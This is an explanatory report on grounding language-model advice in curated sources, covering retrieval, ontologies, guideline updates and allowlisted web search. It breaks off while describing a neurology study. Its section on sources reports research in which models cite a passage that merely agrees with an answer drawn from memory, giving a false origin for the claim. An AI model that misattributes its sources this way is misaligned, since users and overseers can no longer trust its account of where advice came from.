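# Keeping Language-Model Advice Tied to Curated Sources: Web Retrieval, Source Labels and Rules for Conflicting Evidence

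## How a language model answers from outside sources

A decision-support tool is software that helps a person decide what to do by applying knowledge of a field to the facts of one case. Medicine has had such tools since the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional kind, in which the program matches a patient's characteristics to a computerized knowledge base and shows an assessment or recommendation to the clinician, who then decides. The knowledge consists of rules written by people. For example, one rule might raise an alert when a patient is listed as taking two medicines that interact dangerously. MYCIN, an early program for choosing antibiotics, used such rules. *Interval Coded Scoring* notes that many systems of MYCIN's generation could show on request which rules led to a conclusion, so a doctor who doubted the advice could review them.

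Writing the rules is slow. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, attribute the expense to repeated rounds of work between developers and clinicians, who also have patients to look after. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. A tool built on one can take in a referral letter or a question in ordinary English and write its advice as prose. *A roadmap for medical large language models* identifies this ability to handle unstructured language as a difference from rule-based systems, and adds that a merely plausible suggestion may influence a clinician's judgment. Smirnov, Levashova and Ponomarev, in *Decision Support Based on Large Language Models*, collected examples outside medicine, from fire evacuation, freight transport, city management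 and building permits. Because these tools don't work from a list of rules, their advice has no record of where it came from unless the designer builds one.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The usual starting point is to hand the model some documents and have it answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and joined two components: a retriever that searched those passages, and a generator, a language model that wrote the answer. For a question *x*, the retriever assigns each passage *z* a probability of being relevant, and the generator assigns each possible answer *y* a probability given that passage. In the simpler of their two versions, the system adds up the products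 over the best-matching passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

An answer scores well when passages that fit the question also make that answer likely. Lewis and colleagues trained parts of the retriever and the generator together. Most later systems skip this joint training and paste the passages into the prompt, the text the model receives, when a question comes in. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into seven stages, from preparing the documents to logging what happened.

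Before anyone asks a question, a program converts web pages, PDFs and tables into plain text, keeps the headings, dates and authors alongside, and splits the text into passages. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes one set-up in which each passage is 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and shares 25 of them with its neighbour, so less meaning is lost when a cut falls mid-thought. But passages often lose their thematic connection to the document they came from, as *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) points out. For example, a sentence giving a dose appears to apply to everyone if it is separated from the heading that restricts it to children.

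The program then makes the passages searchable in two ways. For search by meaning, a neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The question gets an embedding too, and the program compares the two lists, **q** and **d**, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

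A value near 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. This is how the system can match a question about hypertension to a passage that uses only the term "high blood pressure".

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, gives less and less extra credit each time a word is repeated, and penalizes long passages. It works well for exact terms such as drug names, statute numbers and product codes. Whether it works better than a trained retriever depends on the task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with BM25, accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but on a fact-checking task full of named people and places it rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two ranked lists, for instance by adding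 the reciprocals of each passage's ranks, which tends to favor passages near the top of both lists.

A search over millions of passages has to be fast, so it ranks them only roughly. A slower model then rescores the top results, a step called reranking, typically by processing the question and each passage together. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that gives the language model only the five best passages after reranking, so lower-ranked passages cannot influence the answer, however authoritative they are.

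Finally, the program removes duplicate passages and puts the rest into the prompt with their sources and dates. It adds an instruction to answer from these passages, cite them, and decline to answer if they don't contain enough information. This instruction is only text in the prompt, so the model can still draw on material outside the passages when it writes its answer.

In newer systems, the model also directs the search. It may reword the question, split it up, judge the first results and search again. Van Duijn and colleagues call this agentic RAG. One technique they describe is to have the model draft a hypothetical answer and then look for passages that resemble it. This often helps, but the draft is based on what the model learned in training, so a wrong draft can lead the search to passages that resemble the error.

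### Three places a statement can come from

A statement in the finished advice may come from a *curated knowledge base*, a collection that named people or bodies have selected, checked and agreed to maintain, such as a hospital's own list of approved drugs. It may also come from *retrieved web or scholarly text* that nobody responsible for the tool has vetted, or from *model memory*, what the model can state from training alone, which papers usually call parametric knowledge. Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, contrast this memory with a database. Model memory is stored implicitly in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It stops at the date of training, and nobody can reliably query it for a single fact.

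*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) compares tools that write treatment advice with and without outside sources. One version works from the case summary alone, while others search the web or PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. A clinician who saw only the recommendations would find it hard to tell which versions had looked anything up.

A model given retrieved passages can still draw on its memory, so answers from a single tool can also mix the two origins. In the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. They also traced, word by word, which passage the model was drawing on as it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. The retrieved passages influenced the first word of each book title, and the model completed the title from memory. Without retrieval,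 the same generator completed *The Sun Also Rises* when given only the opening "The Sun".

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that when a retrieved document overlaps with a model's training data, copying and recalling can produce the same words, so checking the words cannot show which the model did. To test whether a passage had been in the training data, they compared the model's internal states with and without the passage. This method scored 0.71 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while measures based on how predictable the text was scored 0.55 to 0.60. Even finding that a passage was in the training data shows only that the model could have answered from memory, not that it did.

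A language model can produce an answer it already had and then cite a passage that agrees with it, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. Such a citation may be correct, in that the passage supports the sentence, and still give the wrong origin for the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation could be shifted to another passage. Their model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

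This manoeuvre captured between 9% and 15% of the cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% on a set drawn from the web. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and the best current models may do better. The problem is not limited to small models, though, since Khan and Bhuyan were repeating a test that Wallat and colleagues had run on a model with 104 billion parameters.

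A user can also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models produce that reply. In their main tests, deleting or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the source it reported, so the model was not rereading the document to check. The reply depended on internal state left over from writing the answer. This is mildly encouraging, but they used one-sentence documents and kept only runs in which the model had originally reported the expected source. They do not claim that such reports are reliable in general.

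### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

A curated base can be a folder of guidelines. It can also hold facts in a form that a program can check, and the common form is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. Van Duijn and colleagues give a tiny one:

- Albert Einstein → *received* → Nobel Prize
- Nobel Prize → *category* → Physics
- Nobel Prize → *year* → 1921

A program can get from Einstein to physics in two steps, though no single fact connects them. In a full system, each entity would also point to the text the fact came from.

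An ontology formally lists the kinds of things such a graph may contain, the relations allowed between them and the rules they obey. Smirnov and colleagues describe the ontology as the framework and the graph as that framework filled in with real data. For the Einstein example, an ontology might list persons, awards, fields and years, require that *received* run from a person to an award, and forbid anything from being both a person and an award. A program could then reject "Physics received Albert Einstein" by applying these rules, without understanding the sentence.

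The ontology could not reject every error. If someone adds that Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize, the statement is true and obeys the rules, but the graph now links her to 1921, although she won her prizes in 1903 and 1911. This happens because the ontology attaches the year to the prize instead of to each award. So it matters who wrote the ontology. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) compares three kinds of author: the people who published the graph, a procedure that counts recurring patterns in the data, and a language model. In this report, an ontology counts as curated only if people have checked it and agreed to maintain it.

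### Grounded and true

An answer is grounded when the sources supplied to the model support it, whether or not it is true. Afendulev and colleagues asked their models for the capital of France with different documents in the prompt. They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted the models' own knowledge, and to answer from that knowledge when no document was relevant.

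| Document supplied | Expected answer | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Yes | No |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | No | Yes |

Document collections often include outdated material. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held each of 82 leadership posts, including heads of state, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Using the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader 4% of the time. Using the newer copy, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time. Replacing the documents updated the answers without retraining, which the paper rightly presents as a strength. It also means that a tool with an outdated collection will give outdated answers, each correctly cited to its source. The paper warns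 that no outside source is likely ever to be "entirely factual".

A model is more likely to make errors when it uses the wrong source. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest increase where a misleading document overrode the model's correct knowledge. But the model still made many errors when it used the right source, and a check for grounding will miss those.

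### What the designer has to settle

Grounding makes an answer's accuracy depend on the documents, so the designer must choose which ones to vet and who keeps them current. The tool also needs somewhere to search when the vetted material has no answer. Each wider search raises the odds of a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between two sources or between a source and the model's memory. The tool therefore needs a rule for which to follow. Under an *ontology-first rule*, the curated ontology or database overrides retrieved text that contradicts it.

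That name describes a design and is not a standard term. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, coined "Ontology-First Agent Design" for a different design, in which an expert writes the ontology of a field and a language model derives from it the roles that software agents should fill. *OG-RAG*, by Sharma, Kumar and Li, uses "ontology-grounded" for a method that bases the search itself on an ontology. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) proposes "ontology-constrained decoding", which prevents the model, as it writes, from mentioning anything not in the ontology. A search for the precedence rule under any of these names will mostly return other things.

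Whether users can trust a source label on each statement depends on someone keeping the records behind it. *HepDecide*, a prototype for chronic liver disease, puts guideline passages, a risk estimate and the patient's blood results into one structured prompt, so that a reader could in principle trace every sentence of its report to a source. Its developers measured how often the text went beyond its sources, but they had not kept the outputs or the raters' records, and they withdrew the results. They still advise anyone buying such a tool to examine its retrieval and provenance as closely as its accuracy, because clinicians read the written narrative.

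## How a curated knowledge base is built and kept current

Most of the collections behind these tools were written for human readers, and developers added a language model later. A tool's answers therefore reflect the editors' choices, including some that the text doesn't show, such as which studies they rejected and when they last searched for new ones.

### What curators do

*High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues, 2025) describes the formal procedure behind clinical guidelines. A working group first decides which patients, treatment, comparison and outcome each question covers, and these choices set the inclusion criteria. The group then searches databases such as PubMed, and reviewers discard references that don't meet the criteria, first from titles and abstracts and then from full texts. For a recent update of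 the German guideline on oesophageal cancer, reviewers started with 3,008 references, rejected 2,741 on title and abstract and 195 more on full text, and kept 72.

The group then assesses how robust the remaining evidence is and agrees on recommendations through a structured consensus process. Many groups use the GRADE framework to rate the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately. A tool that copies a recommendation without its grade can make a weak recommendation ("consider this drug") look like a strong one ("give this drug").

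Even careful screening can miss relevant trials. When Borchert and colleagues ran their own search software on the oesophageal cancer question, it found 15 trials that the working group had never screened, nine of which experts judged potentially relevant. The original search had missed six of those nine because its terms didn't include the drug's name.

Each finished guideline gets a version number. The oesophageal guideline, for example, went from 3.1 to 4.0 when it was updated. The number shows which version is in force, but someone still has to withdraw the old one. In 2024 the European Association of Urology recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer. It removed the recommendation in 2025, after the US approval for that use was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*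 (2026) uses this case to illustrate how a model that has learned the older advice can back it with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline, making the error look well supported.

### A reference text cut into passages

The quickest way to give a model a curated base is to split an existing reference work into passages. StatPearls is a free medical reference with peer-reviewed articles. For *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025) downloaded it on March 2, 2025, as 9,559 files, each on the management of one condition. Their program removed licenses, credits, publishing details and reference lists, worked out a title for each file, and split the text into passages of up to 4,000 tokens, overlapping by 100. It also kept a list matching each file to its web address so the tool could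 link its citations.

A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the patient's record and lists possible diagnoses. The program fetches the four closest passages for each diagnosis, and GPT-4.1 then writes a management plan from the record and the passages. Sarvari and colleagues argue that searching with the whole record at once would blur its details. This seems plausible, but a diagnosis missing from the list gets no passages.

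The search index has fields only for file name, passage number, text and embedding, not for date, version or strength of evidence. The tool can link a sentence to an article, but it can't use dates to rank a recent article above an old one. Because the reference lists are gone, it also can't show which trial the advice is based on. The links lead to the StatPearls website, where editors may have revised an article since the download, so a clinician who checks a citation may read a different text from the one the model used.

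Sarvari and colleagues tested the planner three times on each of 21 cases written by medically qualified members of the team. A separate language-model call graded the plans. Of the 63 plans, 62 met all four criteria, and the other failed only because it listed reference 3 before reference 2. Three of the four criteria concerned references and their format, so the result is better evidence that the plans cite sources properly than that they recommend good treatment.

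If such a treatment plan is wrong, the error may have come from the article, the way it was split into passages, the search or the model's writing. StatPearls' reviewers checked only the articles, so their approval doesn't cover a plan the model writes from them. Sarvari and colleagues leave final responsibility with the clinician, who has to review and approve the plan. For tools in England's National Health Service, the law also requires a clinical risk assessment from both the manufacturer and the organization that deploys the tool.

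### A database of evidence summaries

The Conservation Evidence database, which a team at the University of Cambridge maintains, has a different structure, organized around conservation actions. In *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions*, Grimwood and Christie use bat gantries to show why the field wanted such a database. Britain has spent at least £1 million on these structures, which are meant to guide bats above the traffic on major roads, although the evidence indicates that they largely don't work. The database covers more than 8,858 studies and 3,890 actions. Each action has its own page with background, key messages and study summaries, and a panel of experts assigns it an effectiveness category that takes into account likely benefits, harms and the certainty of the evidence.

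This suits retrieval, since each page answers one kind of question and the heading stays with the finding. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the database. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four-option multiple-choice questions from the pages and kept 1,867 after automatic filtering. Two members of the database team picked another 45 and checked that each had one clear answer. Six of their colleagues, who also work with the database, answered these 45 with the website open.

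The models were tested on the exam under six conditions. Three involved no search and gave the models either no documents, the page the question came from, or that page plus an unrelated one. The other three used keyword search, search by meaning, or a hybrid that took the top five pages from each and reranked them. Every search passed two pages to the model.

| | No documents | Correct page supplied | Hybrid search | Hybrid search, 45 checked questions |
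|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.5% | 94.9% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.4% | 93.4% | 83.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 90.4% | 80.1% | 86.7% |
| Human experts (mean) | | | | 94.8% |

On the checked questions, only the smallest Llama model did significantly worse than a randomly chosen expert, and no model did significantly better. The experts took a median of 140 seconds per question and identified the source page 87.8% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the hybrid search.

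On the larger set, keyword search found the right page for 61.8% of questions, search by meaning for 75.2% and the hybrid for 83.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy was five points lower with the hybrid search than when it was given the right page. Adding an unrelated page to the right one lowered its accuracy by less than a point, so most of the five-point drop probably came from missing pages. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may answer better from a given page, but they would still depend on the search to find it.

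Two features of the exam make it easier than real use. Iyer and colleagues drew questions only from the 2,250 actions with at least one study, so they never tested whether a model reports that the database has no evidence. They also dropped questions that asked only for the effectiveness category, which depends on the experts' judgment. The exam therefore shows that models can find and read a summary, but not whether they pass on the experts' verdict correctly.

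### An ontology that organizes the search

Sharma and colleagues go a step further with OG-RAG and reorganize documents around an ontology before any search takes place. Their ontology is a set of triples (*s*, *a*, *v*): an entity such as Crop, an attribute such as "has growing zone", and a value. The value is either another entity or a blank, written φ, for the documents to fill:

$$O \subseteq S \times A \times (S \cup \{\phi\})$$

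GPT-4o reads the documents in pieces of 8,192 tokens and fills in the blanks. From a text on Indian farming, it might produce a block for soybean in the Madhya Pradesh growing zone, with JS 335 and JS 95-60 as the recommended seed varieties and a seeding rate of 60 to 80 kg per hectare. Each zone gets its own block, so values for one zone don't overwrite those for another.

Each block is nested, with seeds inside a zone inside a crop. The program flattens it into key–value pairs whose keys give the whole path, such as "Crop, has growing zone, has seed recommendations, has seeding rate" with the value "60–80 kg/ha". It then groups related pairs into hyperedges, which can join any number of points, whereas an ordinary graph link joins two. When the program makes a group for the seeds, it copies in the facts about the crop and the zone, so the seeding rate keeps its context. This addresses the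 problem of a dose being separated from the heading that restricts it to children.

When a question *Q* arrives, the program compares its embedding *Z(Q)* with the embeddings of all keys and all values, and keeps the *k* best matches of each kind:

$$N(Q) = \operatorname{top}_k \langle Z(s \oplus a), Z(Q) \rangle \,\cup\, \operatorname{top}_k \langle Z(v), Z(Q) \rangle$$

Here *s* ⊕ *a* is the key. For "Which soybean seeds are grown in Madhya Pradesh?", the key for variety names and the values "Soybean" and "Madhya Pradesh" should match. The program then picks the group that contains the most matched pairs, removes those pairs from consideration, and repeats until it has covered them all or reached a limit. The model receives the chosen groups as its context.

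This selection is not always optimal, although Sharma and colleagues call it that. Covering a list with the fewest groups is the set-cover problem, and picking the largest group first can select more groups than necessary. Suppose the matched pairs are numbered 1 to 6 and the groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The program would start with the group of four and then need both of the others, though those two alone cover every pair. Usually this only makes the prompt a little longer, but under a tight limit it could leave out a needed fact.

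The tests used 85 expert-written documents about soybean and wheat in India, as well as news articles. In the results below, recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved context supports. Correctness, measured on GPT-4o's answers, combines factual overlap with similarity of meaning. RAPTOR is an alternative method that clusters similar passages and adds summaries of them.

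| | Recall: soybean | Recall: wheat | Recall: news | Correctness: soybean | Correctness: wheat | Correctness: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| RAPTOR | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| OG-RAG | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The advertised gains of 55% in recall and 40% in correctness fit the relative improvement over RAPTOR on soybean. On wheat the recall gain over RAPTOR is about 12%, and on news there is none. The gains over ordinary retrieval are far larger, but that baseline was weak. It recovered 1% of the relevant claims and had no keyword search or reranking. A language model wrote the test questions, and GPT-4o helped score the answers.

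Sixteen volunteers used a scale from 1 to 4 to rate how well the retrieved context supported an answer, and gave OG-RAG 3.46 and ordinary retrieval 2.67. They were also faster with OG-RAG, taking 44 seconds instead of 61, but the margins of error overlap widely. Sharma and colleagues also deleted attributes from the ontology at random, and performance held up until about half were gone, so an ontology apparently doesn't have to be complete to help with search.

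Several specialists in crop cultivation reviewed the agricultural ontology, the list of entities and attributes. Their review doesn't ensure that the values are accurate, because GPT-4o filled those in. If the model misread a seeding rate, the wrong number would still appear in a valid field under an expert-approved heading.

### Rules and thresholds that check the answer

OG-RAG uses its ontology to find facts, while *AgroLLM* (Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues, 2026) also uses structured knowledge to check what the model writes. Its knowledge base consists of 19 agricultural textbooks, totalling 5,296 pages. Software extracts from these books the concepts that match the United Nations' agricultural vocabulary, causal rules in forms such as "if X then Y", and numerical thresholds for things like nutrients, moisture and temperature. The system uses this extracted knowledge to filter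 out passages that conflict with the rules and to add relevant rules to the prompt. After the model drafts an answer, a checker looks for numbers beyond the thresholds, contradictions of the rules and impossible states. If it finds any of these, it returns the draft with a note naming the violated rule, and the model tries again, up to a set number of times.

In one example, the model with ordinary retrieval advised 350 kg of nitrogen per hectare for wheat at early tillering, the stage when the plant starts growing side shoots. The layer has a maximum of 300 kg, so the checker rejected the draft, and the revised answer gave 40 to 80 kg. This limit is loose enough that a draft recommending 250 kg would have passed the same check.

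Ravindran and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with and without the layer on 504 questions. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8% for Mistral-7B, from 85.8% to 88.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 93.6% to 95.2% for GPT-4o mini. These are gains of 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points, not the 1.71 to 4.07 points they give, which are relative percentages. For the best model, the gain is about eight questions. Accuracy may understate the layer's value, because numerical violations made up 41% of the errors under ordinary retrieval and a wrong dose does more damage than a vague explanation. They report that regeneration fixed 78% to 86% of the numerical, threshold and causal inconsistencies. They took some of their reference answers from the retrieved passages, though they also checked answers by hand against the books.

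When the search finds no relevant passage, AgroLLM answers from what the model learned in training. The threshold check still applies, but an answer that passes it can reach a farmer without support from a textbook.

### Ontologies drafted by language models

Ontologies, like decision rules, are slow to write by hand because experts and engineers have to work through them together. Le, Abel and Gouspillou (2026), in *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models*, add that large projects are prone to omissions and inconsistencies. They used a language model to help build an ontology of customer profiles for used-vehicle sales and report that construction was much faster. Teams usually work in short cycles. They write competency questions, which the finished ontology should be able to answer, then draft a piece, test it and revise it. A model can draft material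 for many of these steps, including the documentation and test cases.

Mridul, Talukder and Seneviratne (2026) note in *GrOIL*, citing earlier studies, that a language model writing freely invents terms, leaves gaps and gives relations inconsistent types. In their system, software first turns documents into a graph of facts and collects candidate terms from it, dropping rare ones and clustering variants of the same term. The language model then makes only small decisions, such as naming a cluster, choosing which kinds of things a relation may connect, or placing a class in the hierarchy. When it has to select a term, it must pick from a fixed list. Every term in the output has a record that traces it to the source passages.

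On two life insurance contracts, the resulting ontologies covered 85% and 77% of the competency questions. Ontologies that a language model wrote directly covered 63% and 40%, and those from a team of language-model agents covered 62% and 44%. No person designed the ontologies' structure, and Mridul and colleagues present the output as something for people to refine.

One of their examples shows why that refinement matters. If the documents repeatedly describe the policy owner as a person, the system concludes that every policy owner is a kind of person. But a company or a trust can also own a life insurance policy. The rule would be wrong even though its provenance record correctly traced it to real contracts owned by people. An insurance specialist would spot the error at once. If it went uncorrected, a program that uses the ontology to check answers would reject a correct statement about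 a policy owned by a company.

These drafts aren't curated just because they come from good documents. OG-RAG's crop ontology has passed expert review, but to count as curated it also needs someone to keep it up to date. For AgroLLM, people chose the textbooks and verified the labels on the passages, but software extracted the rules. If a provenance label calls all of this "curated", readers can't tell that part of it was never checked. It is safer to start from an ontology that experts already maintain and have the model only sort new text into it. OntoGPT works this way, and *Assessing the effectiveness of ontology-grounded AI term extraction using OntoGPT* evaluates it for environmental research.

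### Gaps and local bias

Of the 3,890 actions in Conservation Evidence, 1,640 have no studies on them. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the existing studies may over-represent certain regions, species and languages. Their models did worst on reptiles, on butterflies and moths, and on the control of freshwater invasive species. Relying on a model's memory instead doesn't fix this. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) found that models' knowledge of threatened species was biased towards charismatic vertebrates, so a little-studied insect can easily be missing from both the database and the model's memory.

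Curated advice is also local. A seeding rate for Madhya Pradesh is no use in Kansas, and Ravindran and colleagues admit that their textbooks under-represent regional practice. In medicine, a recommendation depends partly on which drugs a country has approved. A guideline imported from another country reflects that country's approvals, which are not marked in the text. A tool that relies on one publisher, as the StatPearls planner does, also has no second source that could reveal a disagreement.

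### The delay between new evidence and a revised entry

Borchert and colleagues measured how long 22 new cancer treatments took to enter German guidelines, using 15 guideline updates between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations supported by a large late-stage (phase III) trial came an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published. Those supported only by earlier-stage trials took an average of 3.0 years. One recommendation came almost 12 years after the trial result was published, while a few came before publication. These averages cover only treatments that eventually made it into the guidelines, so they don't show how many useful ones were still missing.

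Much of the delay comes after the literature search. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* found a median of 25 months between a guideline's search and its publication, with a range of 6 to 56. The plain-language versions for patients appeared a median of 36 months after the search. Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, requires a search no more than 12 months before publication and preferably within six, according to *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals*. A guideline needs more steps than a review, but a recently published guideline can still rest on an old search, so a knowledge base should store both the search date and the publication date.

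A single update can be slow even when everyone knows it is due. The German-language oncology portal Onkopedia began revising its 2021 guideline on a group of lymphomas in February 2024 and published the new version in October 2025, according to *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*. During those 20 months, a tool that followed the official text would have used the 2021 version. The designer has to decide what such a tool does when a newer trial contradicts the guideline.

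Some organizations now publish living guidelines, revising individual recommendations as new evidence appears. The American Society of Clinical Oncology recently updated its advice on a type of lung cancer based on a single trial. Software can help by flagging trials for quick review. With a filter for phase III trials, Borchert and colleagues' system retrieved 24 of the 40 relevant trials for a Hodgkin lymphoma update, along with only four irrelevant ones. For oesophageal cancer, it retrieved 20 of 35, along with 35 irrelevant ones. This is good enough for an early warning, but a group that relied on the system alone would miss about two in five relevant trials.

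### What happens to the advice after a guideline changes

Without documents, a model tends to give outdated advice. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* found that GPT-4 mostly followed the World Health Organization's 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, but consistently followed the latest one when given its text. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly with 721 questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Without documents, GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. A small Llama model chose the outdated advice 27% of the time.

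Accuracy fell steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that older recommendations have had longer to accumulate citations in the training text. Agents that could search for evidence did between 3% worse and 14% better, so open-ended searching does not replace supplying the right document.

A tool can also seem more current than it is. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models complied with guidelines published after the models were released, partly because new guidelines often keep recommendations from earlier versions. Tests after an update should therefore focus on the recommendations that changed.

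In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 recommendations that had changed between successive versions of real guidelines. They gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for updated advice. They scored whether each answer reflected the change at all, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every relevant part of the change. For example, if a revision lowers a treatment threshold only for patients under 65, an answer that gives the new threshold but omits the age limit reflects the change but doesn't include every relevant part of it.

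The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of cases, was clinically correct in 91.6% and fully incorporated it in 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a small model that Zeng and colleagues studied in more detail, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%. GPT-5 had extracted the changes and graded the answers, so two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses. They were slightly stricter than GPT-5 and judged 144 responses incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

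Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first cut the share of answers that retained outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is within the margin of error. Every updated prompt also contained the old recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much a curator would gain by withdrawing it. But only about 6% of answers contained outdated content, while more than 40% were incomplete. Deleting old entries could fix only a small part of the incompleteness, since most incomplete answers contained no outdated advice.

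## Searching a closed collection, approved websites or the open web

Even a well-maintained knowledge base won't answer every question, so the designer has to decide where else the tool may search. A wider search finds more answers but also brings in pages that nobody responsible for the tool has read.

### Four search scopes

In a *closed collection*, the tool searches only documents that its developer has copied and indexed in advance. The StatPearls planner works this way, as did the models in the Conservation Evidence exam. The developer can list every document the model might receive, repeat a test on the same text, and withdraw an entry when a guideline changes. However, the tool cannot find new documents until somebody adds them.

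An *allowlist*, which some papers call a whitelist, is a list of approved websites. The tool searches the live web but accepts results only from those sites. For each question, it sends the search engine a query and the permitted domains, such as those of a medical society. Revised guidelines reach the tool once the search engine has indexed them, so nobody has to download them again. But the filter checks only a page's address, so it admits everything on a society's website, which may include the current guideline, the version it replaced, conference news and opinion pieces.

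With *open-web* search, the search engine's ranking determines which pages the model receives. Open-web search covers questions no curator anticipated and can pick up a drug withdrawal on the day it happens. It can also return a guideline alongside a blog and a supplement shop, leaving the model to weigh them as it writes.

*Layered search* starts with the most trusted source and widens only when that source has no answer. A hospital's tool might search the hospital's own drug list first, then national guidelines, then PubMed, and finally the open web. At each step the program has to check whether it has found an answer, because search by meaning returns the nearest passage even when the collection contains nothing on the subject. The designer can set a minimum similarity score or have a language model judge whether the passages answer the question. In a database with one entry per topic,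 the program can check whether the entry exists.

Any of these checks can mistake a failed search for a gap in the base. Even the best search in the Conservation Evidence exam sometimes missed the page with the answer. A layered tool that treated those misses as gaps would have searched the web for answers that experts had already written.

A tool can also draw on several sources without layering them. *ShizishanGPT* (2024), a farming assistant from Huazhong Agricultural University in China, combines a knowledge graph, a document collection, a web search engine and GPT-4's general knowledge. A combination like this is layered only if a rule sets the order in which the tool consults its sources and when it moves on to the next.

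### An allowlist for neurology

The most direct comparison of open and allowlisted search is a neurology study, *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025). The study used Perplexity, a commercial search assistant that lets developers restrict its searches to chosen domains, and 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half were factual, and half were patient cases with a question about what to do.

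Three versions of Perplexity answered each question four times using the open web and four times using only aan.com and neurology.org, the domains of the academy and its journals. Sonar and Sonar-Pro both ran on the model Llama 3.3 70B, but Sonar-Pro could take in more source text. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Masanneck and colleagues also asked OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches its own index of biomedical literature, each question four times. The four systems gave 3,640 answers in total.

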